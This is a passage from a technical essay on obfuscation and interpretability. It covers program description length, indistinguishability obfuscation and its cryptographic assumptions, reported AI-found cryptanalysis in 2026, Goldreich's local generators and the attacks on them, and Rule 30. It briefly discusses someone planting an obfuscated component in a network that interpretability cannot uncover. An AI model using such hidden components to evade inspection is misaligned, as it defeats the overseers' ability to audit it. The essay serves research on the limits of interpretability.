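times the weight of the plain program. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted $a \approx 0.38$ for their networks. They measured functions with a different kind of complexity, so the number is only an illustration here. With that value and an obfuscator of a million bits, the obfuscated versions outweigh the plain program as soon as they use more than about 613,000 random bits. An obfuscator that outputs gigabytes probably uses far more.

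A weaker preference for simplicity helps long programs of every kind, not just obfuscated ones. Adding a comment of $|r|$ random bits to $P$ also gives $2^{|r|}$ programs, and describing them doesn't take an obfuscator. As a group, they have about $2^{a|O|}$ times the weight of the obfuscated versions, which is $2^{380{,}000}$ in the example. A learner with this preference would mostly end up with programs containing clutter that a reader can delete.

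Bushnaq's argument from learning theory puts a ceiling on $K$, because it implies that what the network learned has a description shorter than the number of data points. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, so an obfuscated program with a description of a million bits is far below the ceiling. If the learner picked at random among everything below the ceiling, it would again be much more likely to pick a cluttered program than an obfuscated one. But the ceiling doesn't imply that the learner picks at random. Somebody who planted an obfuscated component in a network could easily stay below the ceiling.

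The experiments on simplicity bias don't supply the missing assumption, since they scored functions and not programs.

There is also a reason to expect a low $K$ from trained networks whether or not anyone can read them. Training is a program that takes data and random bits and outputs weights, so the same argument gives

$$K(\text{network}) \le |\text{training code}| + K(\text{data}) + |\text{seed}| + \text{a logarithmic term}.$$

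Training software usually already uses a short seed instead of coin flips to generate the "random" starting weights and data order. (Rounding on parallel hardware can vary between runs, which adds a little to the description.) For a network that learns addition modulo 27, a few lines of code generate all the data, so the whole description may be a short script plus the software libraries it calls, however many weights the network has. A system that learns chess by playing against itself needs no outside data beyond the rules. For a large language model, the bound is much weaker because the training text is very long.

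So someone can know that a network has a short description, and even have that description, without learning anything about how the network works.

### Whether such obfuscators exist

The bound holds for any obfuscator, but it counts against premise 2 only if some obfuscator is secure. Practical obfuscation methods have a poor security record. Jain and colleagues mention a 2021 contest for such methods in which attackers broke all 97 entries before it ended.

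The theoretical record was not much better at first. The first mathematical candidate for iO came in 2013 and relied on multilinear maps, a newly invented tool for computing with hidden numbers. Many variants followed. Some had no proof of security, and others had a proof that relied on an assumption invented for the purpose. Attackers broke many of them, and when the designers repaired them, attackers broke the repairs.

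Jain and colleagues ended this by proving that iO exists for all circuits of polynomial size if three older assumptions hold:

- **Learning parity with noise (LPN).** Take a secret list of numbers modulo a prime, and publish many random linear combinations of them, a small fraction of which contain random errors. No efficient algorithm can tell the published values from random numbers.
- **A local generator.** There is a pseudorandom generator that stretches $n$ bits to $n^{1+\tau}$ bits, for some constant $\tau > 0$, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.
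- **Decision linear (DLIN).** In certain groups with a generator $g$, someone who sees $g^x$, $g^y$, $g^{xr}$ and $g^{ys}$ for random exponents can't efficiently tell $g^{r+s}$ from a random element.

The groups in the third assumption have a pairing, a map that takes $g^a$ and $g^b$ to $h^{ab}$ in a second group. It lets people multiply two hidden exponents once without learning either. Cryptographers get such groups from elliptic curves.

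The proof requires all three assumptions in a strong form. An efficient attacker's advantage must be subexponentially small, roughly $2^{-n^c}$ for some constant $c > 0$, while ordinary security requires only that it be negligible.

The construction starts from an obfuscator that replaces a program with the full table of its outputs. This is perfectly secure, since equivalent programs have identical tables and the table hides everything about the code. But it is impractical, because the table has $2^n$ entries for $n$ input bits. Cryptographers had already found that reducing the size slightly, to about $2^{(1-\epsilon)n}$, is enough, because one can then repeat the compression until the result has polynomial size.

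To get that first saving, the construction encrypts the program so that anyone can expand the ciphertext into a scrambled answer for each input. Each scrambled answer needs fresh random bits to reveal the output and nothing else. Storing random bits for $2^n$ inputs would take more room than the table, so the construction stores a short encrypted seed and expands it with the local generator. The obfuscator therefore already uses the trick that gives Alice's program a short description, and this keeps the obfuscated program smaller than the table.

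Jain and colleagues call the result "quite complex" and list a version efficient enough to implement as an open problem. The 12 GB figure for 32 bits predates their construction, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

They also point out that iO would exist even if efficient algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, because one could then compute a standard form for every circuit. One-way functions would not exist in that case. Obfuscation threatens interpretability only if both iO and one-way functions exist.

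A large quantum computer would break the construction in polynomial time by breaking the pairing groups. The natural replacement is learning with errors (LWE), which resembles LPN except that every published value carries a small error. LWE is closely related to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and nobody knows an efficient quantum attack on it in general. But Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that all the lattice-based candidates for iO rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be false. They show that if LWE is hard enough, a way to obfuscate pseudorandom functions, in an average-case sense that they define, would be enough to obfuscate every circuit, even against quantum attackers. Nobody has yet built such an obfuscator for pseudorandom functions from standard assumptions.

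### The AI-found attacks of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI systems found new attacks on several kinds of cryptography. They affect the ingredients of obfuscation very unevenly.

Alice's generator $G$ looks secure if she builds it from AES. In July, Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found on a weakened AES-128 with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but the attacker must have $2^{105}$ chosen inputs encrypted, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

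Local generators look more vulnerable. On October 26, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that satisfiability problems with short clauses take exponential time. Its algorithm counts the solutions of such problems in subexponential time. Finding the seed of a local generator is such a problem, since each output bit constrains only a few seed bits. So the algorithm also finds seeds in subexponential time.

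This doesn't contradict the assumption in the iO proof, which only limits efficient attackers and allows them an advantage as large as $2^{-n^c}$ for some possibly small $c$. The algorithm also changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it just tries every possibility unless the problem has at least $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe has about $2^{266}$ atoms.

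On November 30, Anthropic released four papers, one of which describes a quantum attack on structured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that structured lattices have extra algebraic properties that make cryptography faster. The best practical attacks ignore those properties, but the new attack exploits them. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a review group of cryptographers, the attack takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps on some of these problems, far fewer than people had thought necessary for large $n$. It is impractical at the sizes in actual use, where it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations.

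Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the other three papers strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices. Ordinary LWE uses unstructured lattices, so Branco and colleagues' route is intact. A version that used structured lattices for speed would now have less evidence of security against quantum attackers.

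That leaves the elliptic curves, on which the pairing groups depend and where public information is limited. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries by AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said the weaknesses were mathematical and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards, but they withheld their methods and didn't name any algorithm.

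Outsiders tried to work out the rest from the NSA's advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", partly because the agency's list of algorithms for operators to look for includes pairing-based cryptography. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list with less confidence, because the agency's earlier guidance had already preferred the same alternatives. Hurst's caution seems right about pairings. The list gives examples of algorithms that don't appear in the agency's existing guidelines (CNSA 1.0 and 2.0), so pairings would belong on it with or without a new attack.

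Later press reports lend some support to Valsorda's view. The New York Times reported on December 7 that the weakness concerns elliptic curves, according to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*. Stone (2026), in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*, adds that one of the newspaper's sources thought only a weaker version was exposed, and that the Ethereum Foundation has called BN254, a pairing curve, insecure. If the foundation's warning stems from the same discovery, the discovery affects at least one pairing group, but these reports are second-hand and nobody has published the mathematics. More detail may be slow to come because the labs have paused their cryptography research at the US government's request, according to reports collected by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*.

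How much this matters for iO depends on how the attack scales. The theorem of Jain and colleagues concerns what happens as the groups grow, so no attack on a single curve can refute it. If the attack works only on curves of a special form, or needs rapidly more computation as curves get larger, iO constructions can use other curves. If it is a fast general method for pairing groups of every size, DLIN is false and the proof no longer establishes security, even against ordinary computers. There would then be no known construction of iO from well-studied assumptions, because the lattice candidates aren't ready to replace this one.

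Even in that case, Bob's program $P_y$ would keep its accepted input secret, because this requires only a pseudorandom generator. However, the program's comparison with $y$ would no longer be hidden.

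## Local pseudorandom generators

The iO construction of Jain and colleagues needs a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. Such a function is simple to compute, which has little to do with how short its description is. A person can compute any one output bit by hand, and a circuit can compute all of them in parallel in a fixed number of steps, however long the seed. The output must still be hard to distinguish from random, though so little computation might seem to leave no room for hardness.

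Oded Goldreich proposed the standard candidate in 2000. It uses a predicate $P$, which turns $d$ bits into one bit, and a list of $d$ input positions for each output. If the list for output $i$ is $(j_1, \dots, j_d)$, then

$$f_{G,P}(s)_i = P(s_{j_1}, \dots, s_{j_d}).$$

The input $s$ has $n$ bits and the output has $m$. The lists form a sparse graph $G$ that connects outputs to inputs. $G$ and $P$ are public, and only $s$ is secret. According to *Linear Programming Relaxations for Goldreich's Generators over Non-Binary Alphabets* (2014), Goldreich conjectured that for $m = n$ almost every predicate gives a one-way function if $G$ is an expander (explained below). Later researchers took $m$ larger than $n$ and asked whether the output is pseudorandom.

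### A few output bits by hand

A much-studied predicate with five inputs is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_5) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 x_5 \pmod 2.$$

Take the ten-bit seed 1011001011 and three lists of positions:

| Positions | Seed bits | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 10, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1·1 = 4 | 0 |
| 2, 9, 5, 6, 8 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 + 0·0 = 1 | 1 |
| 8, 1, 4, 10, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 1·0 = 2 | 0 |

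To invert the generator, an attacker has to recover the seed from the output. Each output bit gives an equation in five unknown seed bits, and 16 of the 32 possible settings satisfy it. The equations share unknowns, so the attacker needs one seed that satisfies them all. Without the product $x_4x_5$, the predicate would be just $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, the equations would be linear, and a computer could solve a thousand of them almost instantly.

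### How long the output can be

More outputs give the attacker more equations. Tan and Vasudevan (2025), in *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions*, survey the known limits. For any predicate with $d$ inputs and a random graph, an efficient algorithm finds the seed from about

$$n^{\frac{1}{2}\lfloor 2d/3 \rfloor} \log n$$

outputs. With three or four inputs this is only $n \log n$. Earlier work had already ruled out generators with so few inputs per output if $m$ grows faster than $n$. So five inputs are the minimum, and for them the limit is around $n^{1.5}$.

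The predicate above shows where that limit comes from. The product $x_4x_5$ is 0 for three of the four settings of its two bits, so the output equals $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ three quarters of the time. If two outputs share two of these three positions, adding them cancels the shared bits and leaves a relation between two seed bits that is correct with probability $5/8$. With $n = 1{,}024$ and 2,048 outputs, there are about 36 such pairs, far too few to connect all the seed bits. With $n^{1.5} = 32{,}768$ outputs, there are about 9,000, and somewhere around this point efficient methods for noisy equations start to recover the seed.

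There is some evidence of pseudorandomness below the limit. Tan and Vasudevan cite a proof by O'Donnell and Witmer that up to $n^{1.499}$ outputs of this predicate fool all linear tests and a broad class of algorithms based on semidefinite programming, a powerful optimisation method.

Other predicates fail much earlier. With the majority of three bits, each output tends to agree with each of its inputs, so two outputs that share an input agree slightly more often than they would by chance. About $\sqrt{n}$ outputs are enough to find such a pair, or 32 for a seed of 1,024 bits. The sum $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ protects against this because it leaves the output uncorrelated with any two inputs.

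Even if $x_4x_5$ is replaced with a longer product, multiplying the equation by $1 + x_4$ makes the product vanish and leaves a quadratic equation. There are only about $n^2/2$ different products of two seed bits, so an attacker with more equations than that can treat each product as a separate unknown and use linear algebra. Applebaum and Lovett used algebraic attacks of this kind to show that no predicate made of a sum and a product is safe with $n^{2.01}$ outputs. For longer outputs they suggested XOR-MAJ, which adds the majority vote of some bits to the sum of others.

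### Guessing part of the seed

These limits apply to efficient algorithms, but a slower attack works on shorter outputs. If an attacker guesses $x_4$, the product $x_4x_5$ becomes 0 or $x_5$, so the equation becomes linear. With $n = 1{,}024$ and $m = 2{,}048$, each seed bit appears in about four products, so guessing about 225 seed bits gives roughly 800 linear equations for the 800 remaining bits. The attacker solves them, checks the result against the other outputs, and tries another guess if the check fails. This takes up to $2^{225}$ attempts, which is impractical but far fewer than the $2^{1{,}024}$ possible seeds.

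With 16,384 outputs, or $n^{1.4}$, each seed bit appears in 32 products, so guessing about 32 bits is enough. That takes about four billion attempts, which an ordinary computing cluster can make. A 1,024-bit seed can therefore be too short even when the output is well below the $n^{1.5}$ limit.

Published attacks do better than this rough version. *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (2021) describes one that chooses which bits to guess so that they determine as many other bits as possible. Another uses an iterative decoder, a method borrowed from error correction, to solve the remaining equations. Both also work against other predicates with few inputs.

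The number of guesses in the rough version is about $n^2/2m$. If $m = n^{1+\delta}$, this is $n^{1-\delta}/2$, so the attack takes subexponential time. If $m$ is only a fixed multiple of $n$, the attack still takes exponential time. In 2017, Applebaum showed that if some local functions are exponentially hard to invert, then under a mild regularity condition there are exponentially hard local generators with $m$ a fixed multiple of $n$.

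The AI-found refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis makes that premise false. Each output of the five-input predicate excludes 16 settings of its bits, so 2,048 outputs translate into 32,768 clauses of five literals each. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm handles $n$ variables and $m$ clauses of any fixed length in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

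Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had independently found such an algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler proof followed within a month. Szeider calculates that neither result helps anyone find a 1,024-bit seed.

### The choice of graph

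Suppose ten outputs used only eight different seed bits between them. Those bits have 256 settings, so at most 256 of the 1,024 possible output patterns could occur, and a random string would fail to match three times out of four. To prevent this, every small set of outputs should use nearly as many different inputs as it can. A graph is expanding if

$$|\Gamma(S)| \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, d\, |S|$$

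for every set $S$ of at most $t$ outputs, where $\Gamma(S)$ is the set of inputs that they use. A random graph is expanding with high probability.

A random graph can still give some pair of outputs identical input lists. At $n = 1{,}024$ and $m = 2{,}048$, the chance of this is about one in 500 million. That chance shrinks only polynomially as $n$ grows, so by the strict definition a random local function is not a PRG. Applebaum and Kachlon showed how to repair this by processing the output further, which makes each output depend on more inputs.

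In 2019, Oliveira, Santhanam and Tell raised doubts about the widespread hope that expansion was all the graph needed. Their attacks exploit graphs whose lists are too easy to compute from the output's number. Their counterexamples required either outputs longer than any polynomial in $n$ or further unproven hypotheses.

Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch*, removed both limitations. They construct graphs that expand almost perfectly, although a polynomial-time test distinguishes the output of XOR-MAJ on them from random bits. The simplest version of the idea uses a plane over a finite field, a grid in which arithmetic wraps around:

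1. Each output is a point of the plane, and each seed bit is a random line. An output uses the seed bits whose lines pass through its point. Two points lie on only one common line, so outputs share few inputs, and the graph expands.
2. Adding up the seed bits at every point gives a table of 0s and 1s. Each line corresponds to a polynomial of low degree that is 1 on the line and 0 elsewhere, so the whole table also comes from a polynomial of low degree.
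3. Such tables satisfy many linear identities. Hair and Sahai arrange the identities in a matrix that is zero for a table of this kind. Each wrong bit raises the matrix's rank by at most one, while random bits give it a high rank.

In XOR-MAJ, the majority votes act as the wrong bits. In the full construction, many of the votes share a few inputs. If those inputs are all 0, most of the votes are 0 and the rank stays low enough to detect.

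Hair and Sahai had found a weaker version. They gave it to Codex, running ChatGPT 6 Astra Ultra, with a suggestion about where to look, and the system found the stronger construction and drafted its proof. The result seriously undermines the idea that any expander is good enough, but it doesn't threaten a five-input generator. With the parameters in the proof, every row of the underlying matrix has more than 268 million nonzero entries, a number that is constant in the sense that it doesn't grow with $n$. The test also depends on the special graph. Hair and Sahai still conjecture that XOR-MAJ is secure on random graphs, and they use that conjecture to build a new public-key encryption scheme that hides one of their weak graphs inside a random one.

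Hair and Sahai cite a 2026 attack on another version of XOR-MAJ, which is not local because each majority vote covers a constant fraction of the whole seed. The attack, by D'Antona, Méaux and Ünal, inverts the function with small but noticeable probability.

### Reasons to believe in the hardness

Proving that Goldreich's function is one-way would also prove that one-way functions exist, which nobody has done, so researchers rule out particular kinds of attack instead. Several proofs show that backtracking algorithms do badly on predicates that consist mostly of a sum. These algorithms fill in the seed bit by bit, looking at only part of the problem before each step, and undo their mistakes. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG* (2020) proves security against any algorithm that reads the output once, as a stream, with memory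 well below $n$ bits. The proof requires a predicate whose output is uncorrelated with any 36 or so of its inputs, so it doesn't cover the five-input predicate.

Tan and Vasudevan reduce inverting the function to distinguishing its output from random bits. To learn whether seed bits 1 and 2 are equal, the reduction replaces each occurrence of either position in the graph with one of the two, chosen at random. If the bits are equal, the outputs still fit the altered graph, but if they differ, some outputs no longer fit, and the graph and outputs together look slightly more random. A program that distinguishes real outputs from random ones detects this slightly more often than chance. Repeating the test on fresh outputs and for every other position shows which seed bits equal the first, leaving only two candidate seeds.

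The reduction works for every predicate, but it turns a distinguisher for $m$ outputs into an inverter that needs about $m n^2$ outputs. For the five-input predicate this proves nothing, because inversion is already easy from about $n^{1.5}$ outputs. By the general limit above, the reduction can prove anything about a generator with $m > n$ only if the predicate has at least 11 inputs.

### Making other functions local

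Even if Goldreich's function turns out to be easy to invert, local one-way functions exist under more conservative assumptions. In 2004, Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz showed how to convert a one-way function of moderate depth into a local one.

Their tool is the randomised encoding. Consider the sum of four bits modulo 2, which depends on all of them. Draw three random bits $r_1, r_2, r_3$ and output

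$$x_1 + r_1, \quad r_1 + x_2 + r_2, \quad r_2 + x_3 + r_3, \quad r_3 + x_4.$$

Each of these four outputs depends on at most three bits. When they are added modulo 2, every $r_i$ occurs twice and cancels, which leaves $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$. The outputs are otherwise uniformly random and reveal nothing else about $x$. For example, if $x = 1011$ and $r = 011$, the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their sum modulo 2 is 1, the same as that of the bits of $x$.

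In general, a randomised encoding of $f$ is a function $\hat{f}(x, r)$ whose output determines $f(x)$ and reveals nothing else. Anyone who knows only $f(x)$ can produce samples that look just like outputs of $\hat{f}$. Applebaum and colleagues built local encodings for every function whose circuit depth is logarithmic in the input length:

1. Write each output bit of $f$ as the determinant, modulo 2, of a matrix whose entries each depend on at most one input bit. The matrix has polynomial size because the circuit is shallow.
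2. Multiply this matrix on both sides by random matrices of a special shape with determinant 1. The result has the same determinant and is otherwise random. Each entry is now a sum of terms with at most three factors.
3. Break up the sums with more random bits, much as in the example. Each output then depends on at most four bits.

The encoding $\hat{f}$ is as hard to invert as $f$, with $r$ counted as part of the input. Anyone who can invert $\hat{f}$ can also invert $f$, because they can use $f(x)$ to sample an output of $\hat{f}$, then invert that output to get some $x'$ and $r'$ with $f(x') = f(x)$.

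One-way functions of logarithmic depth exist if, for example, certain lattice problems are hard, so local ones exist under the same assumption. PRGs can be made local in the same way, but the added random bits make the input much longer without increasing the number of bits gained. Goldreich and Izsak (2012) therefore say the result covers generators with sublinear stretch, which gain few bits compared with the length of their seed. Because iO needs $n^{1+\tau}$ output bits, cryptographers still rely on Goldreich's design for it.

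### The length of the description

Every output of Goldreich's function follows the same tiny rule, but the wiring takes a lot of space to write down. With $n = 1{,}024$, naming a position takes 10 bits, so 2,048 lists of five positions take

$$2{,}048 \times 5 \times 10 = 102{,}400 \text{ bits}.$$

The predicate's truth table adds only 32 bits. Reordering the first three positions in a list or swapping the last two doesn't change the output, so each list has 12 equivalent orders, which saves about 3.6 bits per list. Roughly $2^{95{,}000}$ different functions remain, so by the counting argument used for coin flips, most of them have no description much shorter than 95,000 bits.

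The AES-based generator from the previous section needs about 10,000 bits of code. Every AES output bit depends on the whole key after many rounds of scrambling, so the AES-based generator is much more complicated than Goldreich's function by locality or depth, but about ten times simpler by $K$. Writing out a single 2,048-bit output of Goldreich's function also takes far fewer bits than describing the function that generates it.

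A shorter description needs a graph that follows a rule. One option is an explicit expander, which a short formula generates, but the attacks of Oliveira and colleagues suggest avoiding graphs that are too easy to compute. Another is to generate the lists from a 128-bit seed with AES, which reduces the total length to roughly that of the AES code. An attack that used only the finished graph, and worked on these graphs but not on random ones, would distinguish AES output from random bits. But the seed is public, since it is part of the program, so an attack could in principle use it, although nobody seems to know of one that does.

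The program that generates the wiring with AES prints a shallow circuit, although the program itself is not shallow. So if $G$ is generated from a seed and the usual assumptions hold, a circuit can have a short description, constant depth, five inputs per output and a one-line predicate, and still be hard to invert.

### What locality does exclude

Goldreich's function is also simple by one measure that researchers use for neural networks, low frequency. Each output depends on five inputs, so its Fourier decomposition contains only terms that involve at most five of them. Flipping one seed bit changes about 8 of the 2,048 outputs on average, whereas changing the key in AES alters about half the output. A bias toward low frequencies would therefore not steer a network away from this function.

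But the hardness is entirely inherent, since anyone can read the lists and the predicate. Even if somebody had obfuscated the program, a reader could recover them by running it, flipping one input bit at a time and noting which outputs change. (A flip of $x_4$ only shows when $x_5$ is 1, so the reader would have to repeat this from perhaps twenty starting inputs, or about 20,000 runs in all.) So gratuitous obfuscation doesn't work on local functions. This guarantees little for interpretability, because very few useful functions are local, and even the AND of 32 bits depends on all of its inputs.

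Low depth without locality gives no such guarantee. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) constructs functions that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute. It proves that their values on random inputs look random to any efficient quantum algorithm, assuming standard lattice problems are hard for quantum computers in the worst case. It also applies the result to neural networks. Under this assumption, no efficient learner can predict such a function from random examples, though anyone who has the circuit can read it and run it.

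Bob's program from earlier also fits in a shallow circuit if $G$ is a local generator, here with 1,024 seed bits and 2,048 output bits. The circuit compares each output bit of $G$ with the corresponding bit of $y$ and joins the results with one large AND gate. It has constant depth and every gate is easy to understand, but if $G$ is secure, no efficient algorithm can determine whether the circuit ever outputs 1.

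## Rule 30 and other cellular automata

Most of the description of Goldreich's function specifies its wiring, and the function computes its output in one short step. Cellular automata, by contrast, need very little description, because each cell interacts only with its neighbours, usually by the same rule everywhere. Any complicated behaviour has to come from repeating these simple interactions over many steps.

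The simplest kind is a single row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). At every step all the cells change at once, and each cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible settings, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram, who began studying them in the early 1980s, numbered them by reading the eight bits as a binary number. Rule 30, or 00011110, is

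$$x_i' = x_{i-1} \oplus (x_i \lor x_{i+1}),$$

where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2 (XOR) and $\lor$ is OR. In words, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour. From a single black cell, the first rows are:

| Step | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | Centre | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
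| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, the centre cell and both its neighbours are black at step 1, so the centre becomes 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0 at step 2.

Regular stripes form along the left side of the pattern, but the centre column looks like coin flips. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, counted 500,025,038 black cells among the first billion. A billion fair coin flips would miss an even split by at least that much about one time in nine. Wolfram also tried many statistical tests on the column and found no significant deviation from randomness.

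Like the binary digits of pi, these billion bits have a very low $K$ but look random to a standard compressor.

### A source of random numbers

For many years the Wolfram Language, the programming language behind Mathematica, used Rule 30 to generate random numbers. *Cryptography with Cellular Automata* (Wolfram, 1986) also proposed it for encryption. The automaton is a ring of $N$ cells, so the last cell is a neighbour of the first. The secret key is the starting row. The sender records the value of one fixed cell at each step and adds these bits to the message modulo 2. Someone with the same key can generate the same bits and subtract them to recover the message.

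A claim that Rule 30 is random or unpredictable may mean that the column grown from one black cell passes statistical tests, or that nobody can recover an unknown starting row from the output, as a cipher requires. Neither property involves hidden code, since the code is a single line that anyone can read.

The center column that Rule 30 produces from a single black cell is not pseudorandom in the cryptographic sense, however well it does on statistical tests. It has no secret seed, so a test can run Rule 30 and compare the results. An observer who didn't know the rule but suspected an elementary cellular automaton could quickly try all 256 rules.

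### The prize problems

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this column. Does it ever become periodic? Are half its cells black in the long run? Does computing the $n$th cell take at least about $n$ steps? All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the website of a personal project on the problems.

There has been most progress on periodicity. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. The proof runs the rule sideways. Rearranging the formula gives

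$$x_{i-1}(t) = x_i(t+1) \oplus \big(x_i(t) \lor x_{i+1}(t)\big),$$

so two adjacent columns determine the column to their left, which helps to determine the next one, and so on. If both columns repeated with period $p$ after step $T$, every column to their left would do so too. But a column far enough to the left stays white until long after step $T + p$, so it would have to stay white forever. The left edge of the pattern is always black and moves one cell per step, so it eventually reaches that column, which is a contradiction.

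In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026), a similar argument rules out the simplest kind of repetition for a single column. Starting from finitely many black cells, no column can settle on one colour:

1. Suppose a column stays white from some step on. A white cell's next value is then the XOR of its two neighbours, so the neighbours must always agree.
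2. If the right neighbour ever turns black, it stays black, because its new value is 0 XOR (1 OR anything) = 1. The left neighbour then stays black too. Running the rule sideways gives a white column beyond that, then a black one, and so on without end. But only finitely many cells are black at any step.
3. If the right neighbour never turns black, the same reasoning makes the whole row white. That is also impossible, since the edges of the pattern are always black.
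4. A column can't stay black either, because its left neighbour would then have to stay white.

Condrey leaves every longer period open, beginning with a column that alternates between black and white forever.

The pattern's diagonals are better understood. Each diagonal parallel to an edge eventually repeats. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, proved that the periods grow without limit as the diagonals get further from the edge. This doesn't tell us whether the centre column repeats, because the column crosses diagonals further and further from the edge as it goes down.

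Nersissian also looked for one kind of shortcut, a finite-state machine that reads the binary digits of $n$ from the lowest upwards and outputs the $n$th cell. The first 131,072 cells are enough to show that any such machine needs at least 8,191 states. For comparison, two states suffice for the Thue–Morse sequence, which records whether $n$ has an odd number of 1s in binary.

Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz (2026) prove in *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* that after any number of steps, a given cell is black for exactly half of all possible starting rows. Flipping the leftmost starting cell that can affect it always flips its colour, so the starting rows can be paired, with one row in each pair producing black and the other white. This result applies to random starting rows and doesn't establish the balance of colours when the starting row has one black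 cell.

Direct simulation takes about $n^2$ cell updates to reach the $n$th cell. Nobody has found a way to reach it in fewer than $n$ steps or proved that no such way exists.

Solutions to these problems would have little bearing on cryptography. The Thue–Morse sequence never repeats and has equal proportions of 0s and 1s, yet its $n$th term, counting from zero, is easy to find by checking whether the binary form of $n$ has an odd or even number of 1s. The third question is more demanding, because $n$ has only about $\log_2 n$ binary digits, so $n$ steps is exponential in the length of the input. But even a proof that no shortcut exists would concern running the rule forwards from a known start, and would not show that an unknown start is hard to recover.

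### Recovering the starting row

A single step of Rule 30 on a ring of cells is easy to undo. If you know the new row and the old values of two adjacent cells, you can use the rule to work out the old value of the cell to their left, then repeat this all the way round the ring. The last two values must match the two you started with. Two cells have only four possible pairs of values, so trying all four finds every possible previous row.

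A row in Rule 30 usually has exactly one predecessor. Wolfram estimated in 1986 that, on a ring of $N$ cells, the fraction of rows for which this fails is about $0.85^N$, or about one in a billion for 127 cells. Someone who sees a whole row can therefore run the automaton backwards almost as easily as forwards, even over thousands of steps. If the Rule 30 cipher is secure, it can only be because it reveals one cell per step and keeps the others secret.

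The sideways formula also undermines this. An attacker who knows part of the message knows part of the output column. If they also knew the column just to its right, they could fill in everything to the left, which on a ring includes the whole starting row. Wolfram noted this in the original proposal, crediting Carl and Richard Feynman, but expected finding the second column to take more than polynomial time.

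Meier and Staffelbach (1991), in *Analysis of Pseudo Random Sequences Generated by Cellular Automata*, found that it was much easier than it looked. Their attack uses about $N$ known output bits and goes as follows:

1. Choose random starting values for the $N-1$ cells to the right of the output cell.
2. Run the rule forwards on those cells, with the known output column as their left boundary. This gives a candidate for the column next to the output.
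3. Run the rule sideways from the two columns to get a candidate starting row.
4. Run the generator from that row. If it doesn't reproduce the known output, try again with new random values.

On the face of it, this just replaces a guess at the key with another guess of the same length. But the guess in step 1 can be almost entirely wrong and still give the right column. In a small example by Meier and Staffelbach, the ring has five cells, the secret row is 01011, and the first cell produces the output 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Suppose the attacker guesses that the cell to its right starts out black. That cell's next values are

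- 0 XOR (1 OR anything) = 1,
- 0 XOR (1 OR anything) = 1,
- 1 XOR (1 OR anything) = 0.

So the neighbouring column is 1, 1, 1, 0, whatever the attacker guessed for the other three cells. Running the rule sideways from there gives starting values of 1, 1, 0 and 1 for the next four cells to the left, which on the ring are the other four cells of the secret row. Half of all guesses therefore succeed.

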